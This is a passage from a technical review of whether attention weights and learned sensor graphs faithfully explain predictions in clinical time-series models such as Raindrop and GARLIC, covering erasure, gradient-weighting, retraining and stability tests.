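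They then removed items in order of attention until the model's answer changed, and did the same in order of gradient. A good ranking should need few removals. In 10 of the 16 models that mixed information between words or sentences before the attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking for over half of the documents. In models without such mixing, attention did about as well as the gradient or better. This fits the results of Jain and Wallace, who also tested a simple model that processed each word separately and found correlations between attention and gradient of 0.48 to 0.84.

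### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the evidence on correlations but objected to Jain and Wallace's altered weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters that it learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had instead searched for new weights separately for every document, without using those parameters. An average film review has 179 words, and the model combines their weights into a single number. Many combinations can therefore give the same result. No one had shown that any actual model would produce the weights that Jain and Wallace found.

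Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the tasks needed attention. They trained models that gave every word the same weight and compared their F1 scores with those of models that learned the weights. F1 combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. Equal weights reduced the score from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one set of news articles. They excluded the news datasets from the debate because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

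As a fairer test, they trained an adversary, a complete model that had to imitate the original's predictions while using different attention weights:

loss = difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention weights

The constant λ sets how strongly training rewards attention weights that differ from the original model's. This method was much more constrained than the earlier search because one set of parameters had to work for all documents. In many cases, training still produced an adversary that performed about as well as the original with different attention weights. On film reviews, one adversary had an F1 score of 0.905, against 0.902 for the original, although their attention weights differed by 0.615 out of a maximum of about 0.69.

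They then gave each set of weights to a simpler network that processed each word separately. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the adversary's. The original weights, unlike the adversary's, therefore contained information about which words matter for the task.

That result answers the objection that attention is arbitrary, but it doesn't show that the weights explain the original model's predictions. A word can be informative about a film's rating even if this model's prediction didn't depend on it. The adversarial model also confirms part of Jain and Wallace's argument, because it predicts equally well with a very different attention map. Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that this should concern anyone who wants attention to give the one true explanation of a prediction, but maintained that it can still give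 a plausible one.

### The same tests on clinical notes

*An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace, 2019) repeated the original experiments on notes from MIMIC-III and on the records of 7,174 patients who had hip or knee surgery at Massachusetts General Hospital. The table shows the average correlations between attention and gradient for these experiments and for the two earlier tasks that used MIMIC discharge summaries. A range means that the correlation differed between patients with and without the outcome.

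| Task | Recurrent model | Model that processes words separately |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes (Jain and Wallace) | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 |
| Acute or chronic anaemia (Jain and Wallace) | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.37–0.38 | 0.64–0.65 |
| Death within a year | 0.33–0.35 | 0.76 |
| Complications of knee surgery | 0.38–0.49 | 0.60–0.65 |
| Complications of hip surgery | 0.24–0.33 | 0.55–0.59 |
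| 25 acute-care diagnoses | 0.24 | 0.89 |

Attention raised the recurrent model's AUROC for death within a year from 74 to 83, but the particular weights mattered less. Jain and colleagues replaced them with weights from a separate logistic regression, a simple model that assigns each word a fixed importance. The AUROC for death fell from 83 to 80, and for complications of knee surgery it rose from 79 to 81. When they also used the replacement weights during training, the AUROC was 82 for death and 81 for complications.

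They also found altered weights that left most predictions unchanged, but Wiegreffe and Pinter's earlier objection applies to this part of the study because the rest of the model stayed fixed. The objection does not apply to the models trained with replacement weights, which are complete models that predict about as well as the original. Their attention maps can look very different from the original's, so a model may need some way of emphasising relevant words without needing the particular emphasis shown in the figure.

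### From words to sensors

The finding about mixing applies most directly to Raindrop. In its first layer, each message starts from a reading of one sensor, much as the simple text model processes each word separately. In the second layer, the nodes already contain messages from other sensors, just as a recurrent network's representation of a word contains information from neighbouring words. First-layer weights should therefore follow influence more closely than second-layer weights. The published graphs use the final edge weights, which multiply the weights from both layers.

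The objection to freely altered weights also applies here. Raindrop computes its weights from a patient's readings, so an experimenter who changes them patient by patient can break that relationship and test a model that no training run could produce. Changing the entries of GARLIC's matrix W is less artificial because they are free parameters. But all patients share W, so a convincing alternative must preserve the predictions for all of them. Finding different weights that give the same risk for one patient proves little, because a sepsis model with 578 edges and one output allows many such sets of weights.

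Most of the debate concerned softmax weights, which must add up to 1. Raindrop uses a sigmoid when a sensor reports alone, so its weights can all be large or all be small, which makes their absolute size hard to interpret. If every edge weight leaving respiration rate fell from 0.8 to 0.4 and the sensor's learned multiplier, wᵤ, rose from 1 to 2, its messages would stay the same, but the graph would show weaker connections. A softmax prevents all the weights entering a node from shrinking together, but multipliers can still offset changes in individual weights.

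The kind of weight also affects how researchers should run the tests. With ten senders, equal attention under a softmax means a weight of 0.1 each. Equal sigmoid weights could all be 0.5 or all be 1, and the messages would be twice as large in the second case. Removing an edge under a softmax strengthens the others, whereas removing a sigmoid edge leaves the node with less input. Raindrop uses either a softmax or a sigmoid, depending on how many sensors have a reading at that moment, so researchers reporting an experiment on its edges need to specify which one they used.

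### Weighting attention by its gradient

One repair is to put the missing factor back. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight:

Ā = average over heads of max(0, A × gradient of the output with respect to A)

A is the table of attention weights in one layer. Heads are separate sets of attention weights that a layer computes side by side. In the earlier example, the respiration edge has a weight of 0.9 and a gradient of 0.1, so it scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The lactate edge has a weight of 0.2 and a gradient of 2, so it scores 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The corrected ranking therefore puts lactate above respiration, reversing the order given by the weights alone.

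The rule replaces negative products with zero. An edge that lowers the predicted risk of sepsis would therefore not appear in an explanation of why the model predicted sepsis. A researcher would have to repeat the calculation for the output "no sepsis" to find it.

To follow influence through several layers, Chefer and colleagues keep a table R that records how relevant each input is to each element. At the start, every element is relevant only to itself. Each layer then updates the table:

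new R = old R + Ā × old R

Suppose the edge from respiration rate to potassium scores 0.4 in the first layer, and the edge from potassium to lactate scores 0.5 in the second. The update gives respiration rate a relevance of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the lactate node, even if no edge connects them directly. This deals with part of the mixing problem, because the update assigns the score to the original sensor instead of the node that relayed its message.

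Chefer and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier by removing parts of each picture and measuring the area under the accuracy curve. When they started with the parts rated most relevant, a lower area was better, because accuracy should fall quickly if the ratings are right. The area was 24.0 for the last layer's raw attention, 20.1 for rollout and 17.3 for gradient-weighted attention. When they started with the parts rated least relevant, a higher area was better, and the areas were 45.6, 53.1 and 54.6 respectively. Rollout alone gave most of the improvement over raw attention in both tests, so combining the layers contributed more than the gradient did.

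*Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) uses a similar correction to separate the inputs a model attended to from those that influenced its prediction. Gradient-weighted attention also works on some clinical models, and was among the most faithful explanations on MIMIC-IV in the benchmark by Fan and colleagues. The multiplication does not require a softmax, so researchers could apply it to Raindrop's edge weights too.

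A gradient describes only a small change, however, and can badly underestimate the effect of deleting an edge. Suppose a model uses a sigmoid to convert a score of 6 into a risk of 99.8%, and one edge contributes 4 of the 6 points. The curve is almost flat near a score of 6, so the gradient calculation attributes only about 1 percentage point of risk to the edge. Deleting the edge would lower the score to 2 and the risk to 88%, a fall of nearly 12 points. Taking the gradient of the score instead of the risk avoids this error, but the same flattening can occur inside the network. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identifies a related fault in the common practice of multiplying gradients by inputs, which can overstate or understate the contribution of some attention heads.

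### Attribution in graph attention networks

*Ex-GraphRAG* (2026) reports a consensus that attention weights are not reliably faithful attributions. It also cites a limitation that Brody and colleagues found in the standard graph attention network in 2022. That network's attention is "static", which means that all receiving nodes rank the same senders in the same order. If respiration rate outranks lactate for potassium, it also outranks lactate for blood pressure. Raindrop avoids this restriction because its formula can produce different orders for different receivers. *Concept Graph Convolutions* (2026) still treats attention as a contested explanation, and cites the argument that the weights encode information other than importance.

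Shin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, put part of the blame on how researchers read the weights. The usual practice was to average an edge's weights over the layers. Shin and colleagues instead follow every route by which a message sent along the edge can reach the node whose prediction they want to explain:

edge score = sum over routes of (edge weight × product of all later weights on the route)

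In one example, an edge leading to the target node has a weight of 0.9 in the first layer and 0.25 in the second, for an average of 0.575. But the first-layer message must also pass through the target's connection to itself in the second layer, which has a weight of 0.25. The corrected score is therefore 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.475, and the first-layer message contributes only 0.225 of it, less than half.

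To check the scores, they weakened one edge at a time and recorded how the model's output changed. They did this for 100 nodes in each of seven datasets, including Cora, a citation network of scientific papers. They also used an artificial "infection" dataset in which the correct route from an infected node is known. The table compares the two ways of reading the weights for the standard network (GAT) and for GATv2, which Brody and colleagues designed to remove the static ranking. The Cora results come from two-layer models and the infection results from three-layer models.

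| Test | GAT, layer average | GAT, corrected | GATv2, layer average | GATv2, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with loss of confidence, Cora | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Identifying edges that change the prediction, Cora (AUROC) | 72.5 | 97.6 | 62.3 | 96.2 |
| Identifying the infection route (AUROC) | 87.9 | 99.8 | 47.2 | 86.3 |

For the standard network, the correction makes the attention weights a much better guide to changes in confidence, without any retraining. On all seven datasets, the corrected scores of the two-layer models had correlations of 0.69 to 0.88 with the loss of confidence, compared with 0.08 to 0.37 for the layer averages. These results may not hold for other networks. GATv2's more flexible attention made the weights a worse guide to changes in confidence, even after correction, though they still identified most of the edges that could change the answer.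 Shin and colleagues left open how different designs of attention affect their method.

The gain may also be smaller for sensor graphs. In a citation network, some edges touch the target node and others are several steps away, so counting how often an edge appears on the routes is informative. When Shin and colleagues added up the weights on Cora, a citation network, without adjusting for later layers, the correlation was already 0.77. Raindrop's classifier uses all the nodes, so an edge can't be near or far from a single target, and the count may be less informative. Adjusting for later layers should still matter, since it raised the correlation from 0.42 to 0.85 in three-layer models on PubMed, another citation network.

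Raindrop multiplies weights across layers, but this does not make the correction because it only combines the weights of the same edge. A message that went from respiration rate to potassium in the first layer leaves potassium along different edges in the second, for example towards lactate, and the weights of those edges determine how much of it is passed on. *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs* (2025) follows such routes by multiplying the full attention tables of successive layers. But like the method of Shin and colleagues, this uses only attention weights, so it cannot detect whether a message is tiny or negative, or whether two messages cancel out.

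Gradients can detect some cases where a large weight has little influence, but their reliability varies between graph models. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) tested whether the 10% of edges that a gradient ranked highest mattered more to the prediction than random edges. On a scale where 0 means no advantage over random edges, three models averaged between 24 and 31, and the others averaged 14 or less. The test used plain gradient scores, without attention weights, but it shows that an edge's score does not necessarily reflect how much the edge affects the prediction.

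A model can also be designed so that its weights need no correction. *Ex-GraphRAG* follows earlier additive models, in which the output is a sum of separate terms and each term is exactly one component's contribution. However, a model that only adds up one term per sensor cannot learn that a high lactate means something different when blood pressure is low. None of the seven clinical and forecasting models compared earlier has an additive structure.

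## Testing whether the graph and its edges drive the prediction

To find out whether a prediction depends on a learned graph, researchers have to change the model or its input and run the model again. They have changed the whole graph, individual attention weights, and the readings that an explanation ranks as important. The groups that built the models ran most of these experiments. The experiments rarely isolate whether a particular edge between two different sensors affects the predicted risk, which is what a clinician looking at a published graph would want to know.

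### Raindrop with and without its graph

Zhang and colleagues removed Raindrop's components one at a time, but they did this on recordings of human movement, not on hospital records. Eight people wore motion sensors, and the model had to recognise which of eight everyday activities each short segment showed. The full model was right for 88.5% of segments. Accuracy fell to 82.6% without the edge weights and to 85.2% without the attention weights. (The paper puts the first loss at 7.1%, which is the difference of 5.9 points divided by 82.6.)

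These two results are hard to reconcile with Raindrop's formulas. An edge weight starts at 1, and only the average attention weight changes it. Removing attention should therefore also remove everything the edge weights have learned, and reduce accuracy at least as much as removing the edge weights does, but it reduced accuracy less. Chance may explain part of the difference, because scores varied between runs by one to three points. "Without edge weights" may also have meant that no messages passed at all, in which case the experiment compared a graph with no graph rather than learned weights with equal ones.

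Movement data are also a poor substitute for hospital data. Zhang and colleagues deleted 60% of the readings at random, so the gaps carry no information, and all the sensors follow the motion of a single body. In *Irregularity-Informed Time Series Analysis*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) tested MTSFormer, which has a separate pathway for attention between sensors, on the same movement data and on P19. Removing that pathway lowered accuracy on the movement data from 96.8% to 94.6%, but lowered AUROC on P19 only from 88.8 to 88.7. This suggests that a benefit measured on movement data may not carry over to sepsis. The experiment doesn't rule out that combining readings from different sensors helps on P19, because the remaining pathways can still combine them.

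The hospital evidence for Raindrop's graph comes from a harder task, in which Zhang and colleagues trained the model on one group of P19 patients and tested it on another. They split patients either by sex or at age 65. In the version without a graph, they set all attention and edge weights to zero, which isolates every sensor.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC without graph | AUROC with graph | AUPRC without graph | AUPRC with graph |
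|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | 81.3 | 85.0 | 36.8 | 45.2 |
| Women | Men | 77.5 | 81.2 | 33.4 | 40.7 |
| Younger | Older | 80.5 | 83.2 | 31.6 | 43.6 |
| Older | Younger | 78.5 | 82.0 | 36.7 | 44.3 |

The graph improved AUROC by about three to four points and AUPRC by about seven to twelve in all four cases. This is good evidence that sending messages between sensors helps Raindrop on clinical data, at least when the test patients differ from the training patients. Zhang and colleagues did not report the same comparison for the ordinary split of P19, which they used for their published sepsis graphs. They also did not test a fixed or random graph, so the table does not show how much of the gain came from sending messages and how much from the learned weights.

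Raindrop's developers also argue that the graph lets the model compensate for sensors that stop reporting. If so, its lead over models without a graph should grow as more sensors disappear. On P19, the lead shrank instead. With all sensors present, Raindrop's AUROC was 2.9 points above the best of five models without a graph. The lead fell to 2.4 points when the researchers hid the most informative half of the sensors, and to 1.1 when they hid a random half.

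### The dispute over fixed graphs

Two later papers assert that Raindrop does best when it does not learn its graph. Zheng and colleagues write that the "best performance of Raindrop is obtained without graph dependency learning", but they give no figures for this. The Raindrop scores for P19 in their results table are identical to the originally published ones, including the variation between runs, so they presumably describe the model with its learned graph.

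Wang and colleagues, who developed GARLIC, cite that paper and say their own results also show that Raindrop's "best performance comes from fixed graphs". However, they report only one Raindrop score per dataset, with no separate score for a fixed graph. Both papers therefore make the claim without publishing a comparison to support it.

It may still be true and need not contradict the table above. In a fixed graph where every edge has a weight of 1, sensors still exchange messages, and the attention weights still adjust those messages for each patient and moment. Only the edge weights, which the published figures show, stop changing. Learned edge weights may add little, since each is an average of attention weights that the model has already applied to its messages. When Raindrop learns the graph, it also discards half of the edges, some of which may have been useful.

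Settling the question would require training Raindrop with learned, equal and random edge weights on the same patients and publishing all the scores. The code is public, and Zhang and colleagues trained each model for only 20 passes through the data, so the experiment would take little computing time.

Wang and colleagues compared Raindrop with models that have no graph. One is a simple recurrent network that receives each value, a marker for whether staff measured it, and the time between measurements. On P19 it reached an AUROC of 89.2, against 87.4 for Raindrop. Raindrop was slightly ahead of this network in predicting death on P12 (83.0 against 82.5) and well ahead on MIMIC-III (87.2 against 83.0). But a second recurrent network, in which old values fade towards the average, had a higher AUROC than Raindrop on all three datasets.

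These P19 scores are not directly comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues used 40,331 patients and counted anyone labelled septic at any point in the stay, which makes about 7% of patients positive instead of 4%. In their own experiment, a model without a sensor graph predicted sepsis at least as well as Raindrop. This doesn't show that Raindrop's predictions are independent of its graph, because two models can reach similar scores in different ways.

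### Why a useful graph module is not enough

GARLIC has a clearer test of its graph on clinical data. When Wang and colleagues removed the step that passes messages between sensors, AUROC fell from 91.0 to 88.4 on P19 and from 86.4 to 84.7 on P12. Both drops were larger than the typical variation between runs, which was under one point.

On P19, shortening the time window over which GARLIC summarises each sensor, from a lag of eight hours to two, lowered AUROC to 88.5, about as much as removing the graph step. Removing the marker that distinguishes measured values from estimates lowered it to 82.2. GARLIC therefore depended much more on information about which values staff had measured than on messages between sensors.

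Even a large drop in performance after removing the graph step would not show that the learned edges are the right ones or that they matter individually, because almost any set of edges might pass information between sensors well enough. The step can also have other functions, as in GARLIC, where the matrix's diagonal rescales each sensor's own signal. Removing the matrix removes this rescaling too.

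A substitution test can separate these effects if it includes graphs that still pass messages but contain nothing the model learned about particular pairs of sensors. The numbers in this table are invented. Each version is trained from scratch.

| Graph | AUROC (invented) |
|---|---|
| Learned | 90.0 |
| Same weight on every edge | 89.6 |
| Learned weights shuffled among the edges | 89.5 |
| No messages between sensors | 87.0 |

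In this example, the graph module adds 3.0 points, but 2.5 of them remain when the weights are on the wrong edges. A paper that reported only the first and last rows would give the impression that the model had found important relationships between sensors. For a model with a separate graph for each patient, such as Raindrop, researchers should also test each patient with another patient's graph. If the score stays the same, the differences between patients' graphs contribute nothing to performance.

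Whether researchers retrain the model after the substitution changes what the result means. Suppose they put the shuffled graph into the finished model without retraining, and AUROC drops from 90.0 to 75.0. The finished model clearly relies on its learned edge weights, because its other parameters were trained with them. Suppose they then retrain the model, which lets those parameters adapt to the shuffled graph, and AUROC recovers to 89.5. Someone who wants to know why this model gave a patient a high risk needs the test without retraining. The retrained score matters more to someone who hopes to learn about sepsis from the edges, because it shows that predicting sepsis does not require those edges.

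### Removing the readings that an explanation ranks highest

Many explanations rank a patient's readings instead of edges, and erasure tests for readings are more developed. Two standard measures look at the change in the predicted probability:

comprehensiveness = original probability − probability after removing the top-ranked readings

sufficiency = original probability − probability after removing all the other readings

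A faithful ranking should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the important readings should lower the prediction. It should have low sufficiency, despite the name, because those readings alone should nearly reproduce the prediction. Suppose a model predicts an 80% risk of death for a patient. The predicted risk falls to 30% without the top-ranked readings and to 75% with only those readings. Comprehensiveness is then 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50, and sufficiency is 0.80 − 0.75 = 0.05.

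Fan and colleagues used both measures in a benchmark built into PyHealth, an open-source toolkit for clinical prediction. They used MIMIC-IV data to predict death, length of stay, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. For each task they trained three models: a recurrent network called StageNet, a version of StageNet with an added attention layer, and a transformer, which relies on attention throughout. They then applied six explanation methods to about 1,000 samples and compared them with a random ranking. To compare methods with each other, they multiplied comprehensiveness by one minus sufficiency, which gives 0.50 × 0.95 = 0.475 in the example.

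| Method | Beat a random ranking | Beat integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 9 of 9 | – |
| SHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

Each count is the number of combinations of a model and a task. Gradient-weighted attention, the method of Chefer and colleagues, has only six combinations because it cannot explain StageNet without attention. Integrated gradients moves all the inputs gradually from a reference state to their actual values and adds up the gradients along the way. It was nearly as faithful as gradient-weighted attention and works on all three models, but took about 15 times as long. SHAP and LIME run the model repeatedly with parts of the input missing. Explaining all 137,778 samples in the mortality task would have taken an estimated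 300 hours with SHAP and 64 with LIME.

Three of the six methods sometimes did worse than a random ranking, which is a strong reason to test an explanation on the model and task at hand. Fan and colleagues did not test raw attention weights, so the success of gradient-weighted attention doesn't show that a plot of the raw weights would also work. They also tested no models that learn a sensor graph.

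Erasure has a general weakness, which is that it can produce records unlike any in the training data. If a researcher replaces a heart rate with zero, the model may react to a value it has never seen in a living patient, and the change in risk then says little about how much the real reading mattered. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, replace a reading with something based on the same sensor's values at neighbouring times. One version blends the reading with a moving average:

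new value = m × original value + (1 − m) × moving average

The number m lies between 0 and 1, and the method searches for values of m that hide as much of the record as possible while keeping the prediction nearly the same. Readings whose m stays close to 1 are the important ones. Suppose five successive heart rates are 80, 82, 120, 84 and 86. With m = 0, the spike of 120 becomes the average of the five, 90.4. The record still looks like a patient's but no longer contains the spike, so the test measures whether the spike affected the prediction. This works well for readings from a bedside monitor, but a single potassium result has no neighbouring values to average.

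### Removing readings and retraining

Another remedy is to train a new model on the altered records, so that it is tested on the same kind of data it was trained on. Hooker and colleagues introduced this protocol, called remove and retrain, in 2019. Wang and colleagues adapted it for GARLIC and for three older recurrent models whose attention weights serve as explanations. For each patient they kept the half of the readings with the highest importance scores, the half with the lowest, or a random half, and trained new models on each version of the data. The table shows the AUROC on P19.

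| Model | All readings | Top half | Random half | Bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARLIC | 91.0 | 88.0 | 84.7 | 82.5 |
| IMV-LSTM | 84.8 | 82.1 | 76.3 | 79.6 |
| RETAIN | 78.1 | 74.7 | 69.1 | 73.3 |
| DARNN | 74.4 | 72.2 | 69.9 | 70.3 |

GARLIC's scores fall in the expected order, as they did on P12 (86.4, 85.6, 74.7 and 71.1), so its ranking contains information about which readings are useful. But on P19, a new model given only the half of the readings that GARLIC ranked least important still reached 82.5, more than RETAIN or DARNN reached with the complete records.

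One reason is that intensive-care readings are redundant. If the original model relies on systolic blood pressure, mean arterial pressure may end up in the bottom half, although it carries much of the same information. A new model trained without systolic pressure can learn to use mean pressure instead. Because retraining tests only what information is left in the data, the strong result from the bottom half shows that those readings can replace the missing ones, but not that the original GARLIC used them.

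The choice of readings to remove can also leak the label. Suppose an explanation ranks lactate highest for patients whom the original model considers septic, and heart rate highest for everyone else. Removing the top-ranked readings leaves the first group without lactate and the second without heart rate. A new model trained on the remaining data can then learn that missing lactate indicates sepsis, without using any measured value. Because the original model learned from the labels, the gaps in the training patients' data can reveal those labels, while the gaps in the test patients' data can reveal the original model's predictions. GARLIC receives a marker for every missing value, so it could readily use this pattern if it treats removed readings as missing.

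The older models' results are consistent with a leak. The bottom half should do worse than a random half if the models' rankings were accurate, and about equally well if the rankings were meaningless. For all three models on P19, the bottom half did better. A leak would explain this because the choice of the bottom half depends on the patient's data, while a random choice does not. But random removal may also break up sequences that a recurrent network needs, so the scores do not prove a leak.

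Readings missing from the original records add to the problem. Zheng and colleagues gave a version of MTSFormer only the pattern of which readings existed, without their values. On P19 it reached an AUROC of 89.0, slightly above the full model's 88.8. On P12 it reached 74.1, against 84.9 for the full model. Removing half of the readings from a P19 record leaves part of this pattern in place, so a new model might do well even if the remaining values had no predictive use. Researchers could measure this by training another model on only the positions of the remaining readings. They could also give each patient another patient's pattern of removals, which would break the link between the removals and the label.

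Comparing GARLIC's ranking with one based only on how rarely staff measure each sensor would also be useful. Wang and colleagues noticed that GARLIC gives higher scores per reading to sensors with few readings, so the top half of its ranking may contain many laboratory results and the bottom half many routine vital signs. Ranking by rarity needs no trained model and might do almost as well.

The paper's statistical tests are also weaker than they seem. Wang and colleagues tested whether the top half was equivalent to the full record, but allowed a difference of up to five points of AUROC. That margin is nearly twice the 2.6 points that GARLIC lost on P19 without its graph. They also tested for a falling trend across the four columns. A model can pass this test even if its scores are not in the right order, as RETAIN did on P19 (p = 0.003) although its bottom half scored four points higher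 than its random half.

This experiment also reveals little about GARLIC's graph. The importance scores combine the edge weights with attention across sensors and over time, and attention alone could produce a good ranking. To isolate the graph, researchers could recompute the scores with a matrix that connects each sensor only to itself. If the new top half predicted sepsis as well as the old one, the edges would have contributed nothing to the explanation.

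### Erasing attention weights

Joshi and Hauskrecht tested the attention weights directly. For each forecast that CVTA made on the 2012 competition data, they set the three largest weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and measured the squared error again. They did this in both the part of the model for latest values and the part for slopes. The error rose by 0.0417, compared with a change of about −0.00001 when they removed the three smallest weights instead. They concluded that the weights are faithful to the prediction.

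Removing three variables multiplied CVTA's error on these data by roughly 19, from its normal level of about 0.0023. The increase varied greatly between the variables that the model forecasts. The error rose from 0.0025 to 0.0036 for the liver enzyme ALT, but from 0.0015 to 0.1996 for arterial oxygen saturation.

Much of the effect may come from a variable's attention to itself. In one creatinine forecast for a patient with very high creatinine, the largest weights were on creatinine (0.839), troponin T (0.039) and urine output (0.032). Removing the top three therefore mainly removes the latest creatinine value. We would expect the next creatinine result to depend on the last one, and this dependence is not evidence for an edge between different variables. Joshi and Hauskrecht did not run the test while keeping each variable's attention to itself.

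The rescaling may also create a combination of weights that the model never produced for creatinine during training. The three largest weights in that forecast add up to 0.910, leaving 0.090 for the rest. The test multiplies each remaining weight by about 11 so that they add up to 1. Urea's weight rises from 0.015 to 0.16, and variables that had almost no influence now determine the whole correction.

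The size of the error suggests that this happened often. After the erasure, CVTA's error was about four times that of the worst of the 13 competing models in the same paper. CVTA adds corrections to the last value, so if the erasure had only removed useful information, its forecast should have moved towards repeating that value. An error this large suggests that the corrections became misleading.

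The result for the smallest weights is almost guaranteed. In the creatinine example, all the variables outside the top eight share a total weight of about 0.03, so removing the three with the smallest weights barely changes the weighted average, whatever their values are. A more informative control would remove three random variables, much as Serrano and Smith compared the highest-weighted item with a random one. Without it, the experiment shows only that removing nearly all the weight harms the forecast more than removing almost none. It can't show whether a variable with a weight of 0.04 influences the forecast more than one with a weight of 0.01, which is the kind of difference clinicians would read from an attention table.

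### A test for edges between different sensors

A better test would keep each sensor's connection to itself fixed, change one other edge at a time by a realistic amount, and record the predicted risk. This requires only the trained model and the records of test patients, without retraining. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose a patient's edge from respiration rate to potassium has a weight of 0.7, and the average weight of that edge across all patients is 0.6. The model gives the patient a 30.0% risk of sepsis. A researcher replaces 0.7 with 0.6, keeps everything else the same, and runs the model again. The risk is now 29.6%, so the patient's own weight made a difference of 0.4 percentage points. Repeating this for every test patient gives the effect of the edge:

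effect = average size of (risk with the patient's own weight − risk with the population average)

The table shows the results for five edges. Each swap moved the weight by about 0.1 on average.

| Edge | Average weight (invented) | Effect on risk, percentage points (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate to temperature | 0.61 | 0.5 |
| Respiration rate to potassium | 0.60 | 0.4 |
| Lactate to blood pressure | 0.58 | 3.0 |
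| Creatinine to urea | 0.30 | 1.8 |
| Platelets to glucose | 0.15 | 0.2 |

If a paper singles out the edge from respiration rate to potassium, a fair test compares it with randomly chosen edges of about the same weight. The first and third edges are the controls here, and both have a larger effect. The highlighted edge's effect is therefore not unusually large, though it does change the predicted risk slightly. A real study would use a few hundred control edges and report how many had a larger effect than the highlighted one. The swap should also change the controls' weights by about as much as it changes the highlighted edge's weight, because a swap from 0.60 to 0.59 can hardly affect the prediction.

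To test whether an edge's weight indicates its effect on the prediction, researchers should correlate weights with effects across all edges between different sensors (1,122 in P19). Comparing edges of equal weight cannot show this. In the table, the rank correlation is only 0.2. Someone who took the thickest lines in this graph to be the most influential would mostly be wrong, and would overlook the edge from creatinine to urea.

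Replacing an edge weight with its population average instead of zero keeps it closer to the values it had during training, but the average can also be unrealistic. Because Raindrop prunes different edges for different patients, an edge might have a weight of 0.6 in half of the patients and be absent in the rest. Its average is then 0.3, a value that no patient has. Researchers can avoid this problem by using the weight from a randomly chosen patient and repeating the test several times. That weight may still be implausible given the original patient's readings, so researchers should check that the result is similar when they take weights only from patients with similar records.

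The swap has to happen where the model uses the weights. As described, each Raindrop layer sends its messages first and then updates the edge weights. If so, the weights that come out of the second and last layer scale no messages, and changing them could not alter any prediction. A researcher should swap the weights that enter the second layer, and check the code to confirm the order.

In GARLIC and MTGNN, all patients share one graph, so replacing an edge's weight with its population average changes nothing. Researchers can instead replace the message sent along the edge with its average across patients. This removes the patient-specific information the edge carries but keeps the receiving node's typical input.

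Swapping one edge at a time can also miss edges that matter jointly, because one edge can make up for a change in another. Swapping both together would reveal this. With more than a thousand edges, there are too many combinations to test them all, but researchers can swap all the edges that leave one sensor, or all those that enter it, and then look more closely at any group with a large effect.

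## Whether retraining gives the same graph

An edge can pass every test in one trained model and still disappear when researchers retrain the same design on the same patients from a different random seed. The new model may predict sepsis equally well with a different graph. The patients can't explain the difference between the graphs, because both models learned from the same ones.

### Why equally accurate models can differ

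Blood pressure gives a simple example. Monitors report systolic pressure, the peak during each heartbeat, and mean arterial pressure, the average over the whole beat. The two usually rise and fall together. Suppose they were identical after rescaling, and a model sent both to the lactate node:

message = a × systolic pressure + b × mean pressure

The table shows three training runs for a patient in whom both rescaled pressures are 1.5.

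| Run | a | b | Message | Sum of absolute weights | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

Each patient's message is the same under any split that adds up to 0.8, so the prediction error can't determine which split the model learns. A penalty on absolute weights, like GARLIC's, can't determine it either. A penalty on squared weights would lead to the even split, but only because the researchers chose that penalty.

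A figure of the first run would show a thick edge from systolic pressure and none from mean pressure, and a figure of the third would show the reverse. In each run, deleting the thick edge would change the predictions, so each figure would be faithful to its own model, but neither would be evidence that one pressure matters more than the other.

The same problem can arise with three sensors even if no two are identical. Mean pressure is roughly one third of systolic plus two thirds of diastolic pressure, and P19 contains all three. In the original units, a weight of 0.3 on mean pressure therefore has almost the same effect as weights of 0.1 on systolic and 0.2 on diastolic pressure. Models can also differ in the route a message takes. If respiration rate has to pass through another node to reach the risk score, potassium and lactate may work equally well as that node.

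Real pressures are not exact copies, so one split usually predicts slightly better than the others. Whether researchers can detect such a small advantage depends on the amount of data. Qian and Qian (2026), in *When Does Forecasting Reveal Temporal Structure?*, worked this out for a model in which one signal follows another after an unknown delay. Given two candidate delays, the best possible method picks the wrong one with probability

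Φ(−√(n × gap) / 2σ)

Here n is the number of observations, σ² is the variance of the noise, and gap is the extra squared error of forecasts that use the wrong delay. Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. If the wrong delay increases the squared error by only 1% (a gap of 0.01σ²), the method is wrong 31% of the time with 100 observations, 6% with 1,000, and less than once in a million with 10,000. More data can make the method reliable when the gap is small, but with exact copies the gap is zero and the method is wrong half the time, however much data there is.

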